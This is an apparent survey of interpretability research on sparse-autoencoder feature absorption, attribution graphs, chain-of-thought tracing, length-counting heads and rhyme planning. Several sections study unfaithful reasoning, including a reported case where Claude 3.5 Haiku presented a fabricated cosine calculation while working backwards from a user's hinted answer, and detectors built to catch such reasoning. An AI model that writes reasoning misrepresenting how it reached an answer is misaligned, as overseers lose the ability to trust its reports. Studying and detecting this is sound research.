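They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think the method underestimates absorption because it ignores main latents that fire only weakly and words where several latents absorb the feature together. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention heads have by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating anything at the word has little effect.

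*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses absorption as one of its eight standard measures of SAE quality. So that the measure works in every layer, it replaces the ablation step with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute M and other latents contribute A, the word's absorption score is A / (A + M). For example, if the main latent contributes 2 and others contribute 6, the score is 0.75. The original method would have found no absorption in this case because the main latent fired. The benchmark averages the score over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

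The new score captures partial absorption, but it is much less strict. With the published settings, any other latent with a positive contribution along the probe's direction counts towards A, however small the contribution and whatever the latent represents. So a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a latent like "short" has absorbed the first-letter feature.

The score did reveal a problem that older measures had missed. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and automatic explanations of the latents generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design. It got only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes, so that some latents have to stay general. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the patterns differed substantially, perhaps because that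 model represents spelling less clearly.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the absorption test as diagnostic, but developers now use it to compare new designs. Low absorption on 26 letters is evidence about SAEs in general only if other concepts behave the same way. Letters are an unusual sample because a first letter is a property of a single token, unlike a plan or a deceptive argument.

### Weekdays, colours and animals

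In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extend the test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals, as they occur in ordinary text. They also propose a new design, SASA, in which each unit is a small group of directions instead of a single one. They argue that a concept such as the months forms a circle, which a single direction cannot represent, so an ordinary SAE needs many latents for different parts of the circle.

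The comparison covers SASA and three ordinary designs, all trained on GPT-2 small with the same data and the same number of directions. The table gives average absorption for SASA and for BatchTopK, the ordinary design that did best on first letters.

| Design | First letters | Ten concept families |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% |
| SASA, six directions per group | 11.3% | 23.9% |
| SASA, two directions per group | 13.9% | 43.4% |

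Both designs had much more absorption on the concept families than on first letters, so the problem is evidently not specific to spelling. But the first-letter score was a poor guide to its size. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised the first-letter score by only 2.6 points and raised absorption on the concept families by 19.5. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because the family test treats a whole SASA group as one unit and the first-letter test treats each direction separately. Among the ordinary designs, BatchTopK did best on first letters, but Matryoshka did best on the concept families, with 46.4%.

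SASA had lower absorption, but it preserved slightly less of GPT-2's performance (98.7%, compared with at least 99.6% for the others), and automatic explanations predicted its units' activity less well (83.2%, compared with 86.3–88.4%). However, its units were better at identifying which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which weekday. A classifier using one SASA group was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a classifier using up to six BatchTopK latents.

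### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption should occur, but it uses the word differently from the first-letter studies. In those studies, the specific latent ("short") survives and the general one ("starts with S") fails to fire on some words that start with S, whereas in *HiPACE* the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear.

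Suppose an activation contains k members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear. Each member is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction and an individual direction of length α, and the SAE pays a penalty λ for every active latent. It could use one latent per fruit, which reconstructs everything and costs λk. Or it could use a single "fruit" latent, which costs λ plus an error of α²k for losing the individual parts. The single latent is at least as cheap when

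λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3 / 2 = 0.375. If λ is 0.4, three separate latents give a loss of 1.2 and one merged latent gives 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15, so merging is better. If λ is 0.3, the losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so separate latents are better. When k = 1, as when a token contains just the word "short", merging never reduces the loss. The formula therefore does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found.

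On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% for all 30 combinations of family size and α. This is weak evidence, because the test compared the same two strategies as the formula. The test mainly confirms that one formula can summarise samples with different numbers of active members. Trained SAEs provide better evidence, and they switched about where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 combinations. The other four, all with the largest families, kept a general latent alongside specific ones.

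The researchers then tested a real language model, Pythia-160m, on 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their preregistered measure of absorption was the share of a family's members that had the same strongest latent. In theory, a higher threshold should mean less absorption, so they predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the two, but they found +0.41. They attributed this mostly to family size, because any latent has a better chance of being the strongest for one member in four than for one in ten. Correcting for family size brought the correlation close to zero, which still doesn't support the theory. The measure also failed in the larger Pythia-410m.

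After this failure, they developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. They used the original 50 families to choose a version for each of two layers, then fixed the procedure and applied it to new families. The correlation was −0.605 across 75 families in layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 families in layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the members produced a correlation as strong.

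Freezing the procedure makes it unlikely that the result is a fluke of the original families, but the result supports a weaker claim than the original prediction. Nobody can observe k directly in a trained SAE, so the researchers used family size as a proxy and then controlled for family size in the correlation. The remaining correlation mostly reflects α, which is how much the members differ from one another. The holdout shows that an SAE represents families of similar members more by what they share, which is plausible, but it doesn't show that the SAE switches at a particular threshold.

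### Overlapping concepts and partial suppression

The example of s and t assumes that the specific concept lies entirely within the general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 SAEs from SAEBench on 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task and found that this is almost never true of real SAEs. In 99.99% of cases, the absorbing latent also fired on tokens outside the general latent's range, and about half of the tokens it fired on did not start with the letter.

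In one SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. Another latent, for the fragment "st", fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". The main latent stood for something like "s near the start of the word" and also fired on words with S in second place, so the label "starts with S" was wrong. Across all the SAEs, only 5% of letters had a latent that closely matched them.

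Sparsity may still explain absorption between overlapping concepts, because a shared latent reduces activity wherever both are present. But an "st" latent that adds the "starts with S" direction will wrongly add it to "estanding" too. This error cannot occur in the two-concept example, and the proof by Chanin and colleagues covers only nested concepts. The best-known explanation of absorption is therefore incomplete for the first-letter task, which inspired it.

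Absorption can also be partial. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe a "soft" form in which the general latent still fires but gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger, so a test that only checks whether the general latent fires would miss it. Strong evidence for "tennis racket" in a picture, for example, should come with strong evidence for "tennis". But in the SAEs they tested, the strengths of general and specific latents were often poorly correlated. Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but remained susceptible to the soft form.

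These SAEs processed images rather than text, and the researchers had no list of true hierarchies. For most designs, they inferred which latents were general and which were specific from how often they fired together. This method can pair unrelated latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent that fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also always weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual rule therefore counted a latent for those two words as a more specific version of the time latent. Mismatched pairs like this could explain some of the poor correlations that Grandien and colleagues found, although their comparison of designs held up when they changed the rule for pairing latents.

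### Whether better scores mean more useful SAEs

If low absorption makes an SAE more useful, designs with low absorption should also do well on other tests. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and led on four other measures. One of these, sparse probing, tests whether a few latents can identify a concept such as a person's profession. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

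The remaining two measures are unreliable. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance where all the doctors are men, and tests whether deleting a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for other professions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked both measures on artificial data with known features. A perfect SAE, built by hand from those features, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation were uncorrelated with how well an SAE had recovered the features. When the tests deleted 500 latents from SAEs trained on a real language model, both scores fell as the SAEs' training progressed, as if training made them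 worse.

Other measures passed more of the checks but were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measure basic reconstruction. The measures' rankings were moderately correlated for very different SAEs (0.44 on average) but almost uncorrelated for the four similar versions (0.08). If a developer tests a small improvement only once, the result could easily be noise.

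The audit leaves out the first-letter absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality. This is a fair reason, but developers who rank SAEs by absorption are still relying on a score that has not been through the same checks.

SAEs have also lost to simpler methods on practical tasks. Chanin summarises three studies from 2025:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression. They tried conditions in which cleaner features might be expected to help, namely scarce training data, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Logistic regression did better in all three.
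- Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *AxBench*, found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting the model, or than steering with the difference between two average activations.
- A team at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a probing task relevant to safety. The title of their report announces that they are "deprioritising SAE research".

No SAE matched the probes on the earlier first-letter task either, so this finding did transfer. An SAE latent is usually a worse classifier than a probe trained for the purpose. It is less clear whether absorption is the reason on realistic tasks. Absorption makes a latent miss cases, but a probe also has the advantage of training on labelled examples of the exact concept it has to detect.

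The best defence of SAEs rests on that advantage. Probes require someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, while an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Tests that start from a labelled concept, including the first-letter task, don't measure this ability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found some support for this defence. When a latent's tokens fell mostly within those of a broader but still fairly specific latent, the broader one was a genuine category 70% of the time, as "news media" is for "Reuters" and "CNN". But 87% of the narrower latents fell under a very broad latent instead, so most of the structure was not this clear.

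Two other findings give reason to doubt that SAEs discover a model's own concepts. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with random features match trained ones on automatic explanation, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. If so, a good score on those tests is weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

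Another reply is that the failures come from current SAE designs, and the steering results for SASA are promising. Dalili and Mahdavi took prompts where Mistral-7B had a 5.6% chance of continuing with the name of a month, and raised it to 78.7% by steering with one SASA group. A random direction of the same strength raised it only to 5.9%. However, they compared SASA only with random and unrelated directions, not with prompting or a difference of averages, which had beaten SAEs in *AxBench*. They also measured only the next token, so we don't know whether the model would go on to write a sensible sentence about that month.

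## Extending circuit tracing from one token to written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens. Even if no circuit found in a one-token task applies to such text, the method used to find those circuits might, provided that researchers can repeat it along the whole text. Most attempts start from the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others when a model predicted a single token.

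### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that the AI company Anthropic developed:

1. Train a transcoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its units, which the researchers call features, take the place of the MLP's neurons. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
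2. Run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, meaning how much each head attends to each token. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. The substitute model now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4, and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature, the connection has a strength of 2.
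4. Trace back from the predicted token and keep only the most influential nodes and connections. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model partly used a shortcut. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers checked it on the original by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

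### What a single graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Much of the difficulty comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not why the model attended to that word, which induction heads explain. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the letter B in the prompt to the answer B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

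Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later filled part of this gap by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. On the multiple-choice question, the important heads favoured positions with an active "correct answer" feature. But the researchers had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influence through the MLPs is no longer a simple sum and the results may hold only for the prompt studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions. Franco and colleagues trace attention without a substitute model, but their traces stop at the MLPs.

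Transcoders are also inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model without error nodes, on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. It chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. Error nodes close this gap, but nobody can interpret them and they have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

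Two further limits matter when comparing many graphs. A graph normally shows only active features, so it misses cases where the model answers because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. Features can also be too specific, like the latents that cause absorption. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", yet no single feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs may therefore show the same mechanism through different features, which makes the match hard to see.

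### Why hundreds of graphs don't explain an answer

In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) tried the most direct extension of circuit tracing. They built a graph for the last token of an answer, found which earlier tokens contributed to it, and built a graph for each of those that the model had written. They repeated this until only tokens from the question remained. On models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this took between half an hour and three hours per answer on one H200, a high-end GPU.

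A chain of graphs is also less reliable than any one of them. If each connection independently had a 90% chance of being right, a path through eight connections would be entirely right only 43% of the time. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that noisy tracing produces missing and spurious connections. Their graph for an answer also leaves out the strength of each connection, so a token that mattered slightly looks the same as one that decided the outcome. The chains still pick out influential tokens. When the researchers kept only the selected tokens, the models gave their original answer more often than when the tokens were chosen by attention weights or at random.

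Even perfect graphs would not fully explain written reasoning, because each one takes the preceding text as given. Suppose a model is evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and writes "7 × 14 = 98" when it should have added 7 first. A graph for "98" would show how the model multiplied, but the model made its mistake several tokens earlier, when it started multiplying instead of adding. Correcting that step would change the text that follows, so the graphs for the rest of the old answer would no longer apply.

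Many tokens in written reasoning only supply grammar or formatting, so most studies explain whole sentences or numbered steps instead of individual tokens. But each graph explains only one token, so researchers need a way to represent a whole sentence with these graphs.

### Detecting wrong steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each written step and used a classifier to analyse it. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features in each layer, the strength of their influence on the output, the density of their connections and the model's confidence. The classifier learned to tell from these statistics whether the step was correct.

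They tested the method on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two. For GSM8K, a larger language model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed many of its labels. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so 50 is chance. The last row shows the best of ten methods that use the model's output probabilities or raw activations.

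| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The signs of error mostly did not transfer between domains. Those learned from arithmetic and Boolean expressions transferred to each other to some extent, but neither set helped much with the GSM8K word problems. This counts against arithmetic as a test task, since the word problems also consist of sums. Training on all three domains restored most of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but less of it on Boolean expressions. One classifier can evidently learn several sets of signs, but this doesn't show that the domains share any signs.

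Even within a domain, the classifier would flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K if it were set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking and present it as a way to study errors.

The classifier does well on arithmetic even without statistics about the shape of the graph, although Zhao and colleagues call the patterns "structural fingerprints". Leaving out all of those statistics reduced the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the statistics about the strength and influence of individual features reduced it to 88.3. The groups of statistics probably overlap, so these drops understate what each contributes.

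The researchers also used the graphs to correct the model's mistakes. To correct the premature "7 × 14 = 98", they set a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer to zero. The model then wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a feature. Both cases were hand-picked, and the researchers don't report how often such corrections fail. A last-layer feature is also very close to the output, so suppressing it may have done little more than stop the model from writing "multiply". It doesn't explain why the model was about to multiply too early.

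### Comparing the computation with the written account

A written step can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful, a different use of the word from a circuit's faithfulness score. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect it with CIE-Scorer, which builds a small graph for each sentence:

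1. Discard tokens the model was nearly certain about. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change.
2. Keep the few tokens that matter most. Trace back from the last of them, counting only features at the selected tokens.
3. Use a neural network to compress the sentence's graph into a list of numbers. Make a second list by averaging the model's activations over the sentence at layer 15.
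4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of list, and measure the distance between the networks. Training makes this distance small for faithful answers and large for unfaithful ones.

The researchers tested it on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to four sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of answers each method classified correctly. The language-model judge receives only the text.

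| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Zhao and colleagues' method | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | Out of memory | 52.9 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 |
| Maths | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.7 |
| Biology | 78.0 | Out of memory | 70.2 |

Selecting tokens reduced peak memory by about half and the number of traced tokens by about two-thirds, which made the longer answers manageable on an 80 GB GPU. Detectors also transferred between question sets better than Zhao and colleagues had found, except for maths. A detector trained on biology questions did slightly better on logic questions than one trained on logic, though the logic detector did only moderately well. In most transfers to or from the maths questions, the F1 score was less than half that of a detector trained on the target set.

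However, the distance probably doesn't compare the model's computation with its words. Both the "internal" and "external" lists come from the model's activations, and training moves them closer together or further apart to fit the labels. People assigned those labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. A high score therefore means that CIE-Scorer agrees with human readers. It can't show that the method detects unfaithful reasoning that looks convincing, which is where evidence from inside the model would be most valuable.

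Circuit tracing has thus been extended to written reasoning in a weaker form. For one token, a researcher reads the graph, proposes a mechanism and tests it. Both of these detectors mainly use the graph as input to a classifier, and a correct classification doesn't explain the step.

### Tracing influence through the text

Other researchers measure how each written step affects later ones without examining the model's internals. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this with AttriCoT, which splits the question and answer into units, usually sentences or steps. It deletes one unit and has the model recalculate the probability of each later unit's original wording. If the deletion lowers a later step's average log probability per token from −0.2 to −1.4, the deleted unit has an importance of 1.2 for that step. This drop corresponds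 to a typical token probability falling from 82% to 25%.

Each deletion gives the effect on all later units at once, without the model generating any new text, so a question and answer with 40 units need about 40 runs. More generally, AttriCoT fits a linear model to the results, so it can also use deletions of two units at a time.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. They deleted the units it ranked highest and measured how much less likely the later text became. On GSM8K, its rankings scored 3% to 19% higher than those from the better version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that measures changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. They also scored far higher than rankings that language models gave when prompted. On one set of logic puzzles, AttriCoT and Thought Anchors scored almost the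 same. The deletion test favours AttriCoT, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to rank the units. A variant that used less compute by only blocking attention to a unit in one layer scored at most about half as much as AttriCoT.

Deleting one unit at a time misses redundancy. If two sentences both state that the total is 14, deleting either may change little. This method also misses indirect effects, because the later text stays in place. Deleting "5 + 9 = 14" may hardly affect the final answer if "14 + 7 = 21" is still on the next line.

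Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, or CAGE, addresses indirect effects. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, begin with any method that scores how much each earlier sentence influences each generated one. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the total influence along all paths is

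Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues use the same formula to decide which nodes to prune, but their nodes are mostly features inside the model, whereas these are pieces of text. Suppose an answer depends 0.2 on the question's first sentence and 0.8 on a written step, and that step depends equally on the question's first and second sentences. The first sentence gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.4. Counting only direct influence would have given the second sentence nothing.

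Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the influence. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. However, this test is based on how the problem ought to be solved, so an accurate account would score badly if the model ignored a relevant sentence. Deletion tests are stronger evidence, and CAGE did better in all 40 on the maths problems, by 16% on average.

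Because the scaling makes the influences on each sentence add up to 1, a model that had memorised the answer would still appear to derive all of it from the text. Setting negative scores to zero also removes any step that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, and say that it doesn't directly interpret the model's internal computation.

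### What each kind of account can establish

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and added a misleading hint that a person had got 4. The model wrote as if it had calculated the cosine and gave 0.8, which produces 4 when multiplied by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. This experiment requires only the model's text, and it is enough to show that the reasoning depended on the hint.

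The attribution graph showed how the model used the hint. Features for the suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Inhibiting those features made 0.8 less likely. Deleting sentences could not have revealed this division, because the model never wrote it down. But the graph covered only one number in the answer, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. It also did not show why the model used the hint at all, because that depended on attention, which the graph did not explain.

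Text-level methods can cover a whole answer, so they could help researchers choose which tokens to trace. CIE-Scorer already does this in a small way by replacing tokens and letting the model rewrite the sentence. When Shen and colleagues skipped that step and chose tokens only by the model's uncertainty, average accuracy across the four question sets fell from 75.5% to 65.5%.

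## Length tracking and planning in generated text

Tracing a written answer token by token can take hours, and the result explains only that answer. But some behaviour that spans many tokens may depend on one simple quantity that the model updates as it writes, such as how many words remain before a sentence has to end. If so, researchers could work out the mechanism on a small test task, then check whether the model uses the same components in other text. This approach has worked unusually well for length, but results are more mixed for planning, where a model selects a word before writing the text that leads up to it.

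### Three heads that count down

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model nearly always got the length right for targets below 11 words. For 24-word targets, its median error was less than four words.

The researchers looked for where the model stores the target length by pairing prompts that specified the same final word but different lengths. Suppose the model answers a six-word prompt with "Tonight I finally bought a telescope" and a ten-word prompt with "Tonight I finally bought a brand new and expensive telescope". The first five words match, so the researchers would cut the longer sentence off after "a" and copy activations from the six-word prompt into the ten-word prompt, one layer at a time. If the logit for "telescope"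 rises sharply, the copied activations carry the target length and the model uses them.

The important token was "-word", which follows the number in the prompt. Patching its activations had a large effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 of the model's 80 layers and almost none after that, so some component must read the length from this token by layer 18. This finding is causal because changing the activations changed the output.

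Dunefsky and colleagues then measured how much each of layer 18's 64 attention heads carries from "-word" to the sentence the model is writing. Only three, which the researchers call countdown heads, had a noticeable output. Head 28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active in the middle, and head 30 peaks at the very end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is highest just before the target length, whether the sentence is short or long.

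The evidence for the heads themselves is correlational, because the researchers measured the size of the heads' outputs but did not ablate the heads. It is reasonable to infer that these heads pass on the length, since the patching effect ends at their layer and no other head there takes much from that token. Ablating them would have tested this more directly.

### Lengths the prompt doesn't state

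The sentence prompts give the length as a number, but a model often has to infer it. Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts containing several random strings of equal length in base64, a format that encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. After two such strings, Llama predicts that the third will end at about the same length.

The researchers suspected that the model stores this length at the backtick (`) that closes each string. They took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the first two closing backticks with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as when the prompt contained shorter strings. This evidence is also causal, and it extends the account from a stated length to an implied one.

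To check whether the model stores both kinds of length in the same way, the researchers compared the keys, which all three countdown heads share and match against their queries. The keys for stated sentence lengths, base64 strings and DNA sequences matched up almost proportionally (r² between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). This means that if the key for 5 words is most similar to the key for 20 characters, the key for 10 words should be most similar to the key for 40 characters. This result is correlational, but together with the patching results it suggests that both the heads and the form of representation transferred.

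### The same geometry in Claude

The countdown heads resemble a mechanism in another company's model. Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to know when to start a new line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the lines have a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum.", would need ten more. The model breaks the line as follows:

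1. Heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line contains by combining the lengths of its tokens.
2. A similar count at each earlier line break gives the width of the previous lines.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two counts to estimate how many characters remain, in this case about eight.
4. Later features compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. Since "aluminum." doesn't fit, they promote a line break.

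The third step depends on the shape of the representation, because an attention head compares vectors by multiplying them. If the two counts are points on a circle, the product depends on the angle between them and is largest when they match. If they were plain numbers along a single direction, the product would keep growing as the line got longer, with no peak at the limit. Claude's counts lie on a curve more complicated than a circle, which twists through about six dimensions and so keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable.

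Each boundary head rotates one curve relative to the other, so that it responds most strongly at a particular distance from the limit. A single head's output is ambiguous. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a head whose output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Several heads with different offsets together resolve the ambiguity, much as Llama's three heads cover different parts of a sentence.

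Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the model. When they removed the dimensions that hold the character count, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break was due. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

In Llama, the countdown heads' keys for length and queries for position also lie on two curves. For heads 24 and 30, the keys and queries match best at about the point where the position equals the target length, while head 28's pattern is slightly skewed. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that both models use the same mechanism. The heads themselves are different, so the models share the algorithm and the form of representation. The Llama evidence for this shared geometry is observational, since the researchers didn't alter the curves to see whether the countdown changed.

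Models don't represent every ordered quantity this neatly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves for bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found simple curves where the model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens. Where it had to combine information across positions or draw on meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This distinction is still puzzling, because counting the characters in a line also requires adding up many tokens.

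### Searching ordinary text

Dunefsky and colleagues next asked where else the countdown heads are active. They averaged layer 18's attention output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, such as two words, and subtracted the average at all other positions. They used the resulting direction as a probe on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. A language model summarised the passages with the strongest responses, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones. The probe responded near the end of:

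- tweets quoted in news articles, which mostly have a limit of 280 characters and no marker to show where the tweet begins;
- SHA-256 hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that always has 64 characters;
- cells in plain-text tables, whose width the model can infer from the row above;
- sequences of coin tosses, and numbers rounded to a set number of decimal places.

It also responded through most of a haiku, a poem in which each line has a fixed number of syllables.

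This search is a stronger test of generality than writing more variants of "Write a 10-word sentence", because every variant would still request a sentence of a stated length, and none would have led to tweets or tables. The search could also have counted against the explanation by returning only passages about word counts or passages with nothing in common. It returned DNA sequences of equal length before the researchers had thought of studying implied lengths. Those sequences led to the base64 experiment, in which the predicted mechanism passed a causal test.

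The search is correlational, however. Nobody has intervened on the countdown heads while the model was reading a tweet or filling in a table, so the heads could be active there without affecting the output. The researchers also chose the examples by hand and didn't report how many of the strong responses involved a countdown. Their probe used the output of the whole attention layer, so some responses may come from the other 61 heads. This kind of search also can't find cases where the model counts down by another mechanism.

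Models also seem to have some information about how long their answers will be, even when nothing sets a limit. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. On school maths problems, a probe on Qwen3-32B was off by 33 tokens on average while the model was writing, compared with 86 for always guessing the median. At the end of the prompt, a probe for the answer's total length was off by 50 tokens, compared with 70 for the median. In one setting, a simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement, so part of the signal may reflect which questions need long answers. These results don't show that the model uses the information, or that countdown heads supply it.

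### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A countdown determines when a sentence should end but not its content. Planning the content is harder, and the best-known example comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a differently structured line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features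 for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked suitable features for the rest or Claude doesn't always plan.

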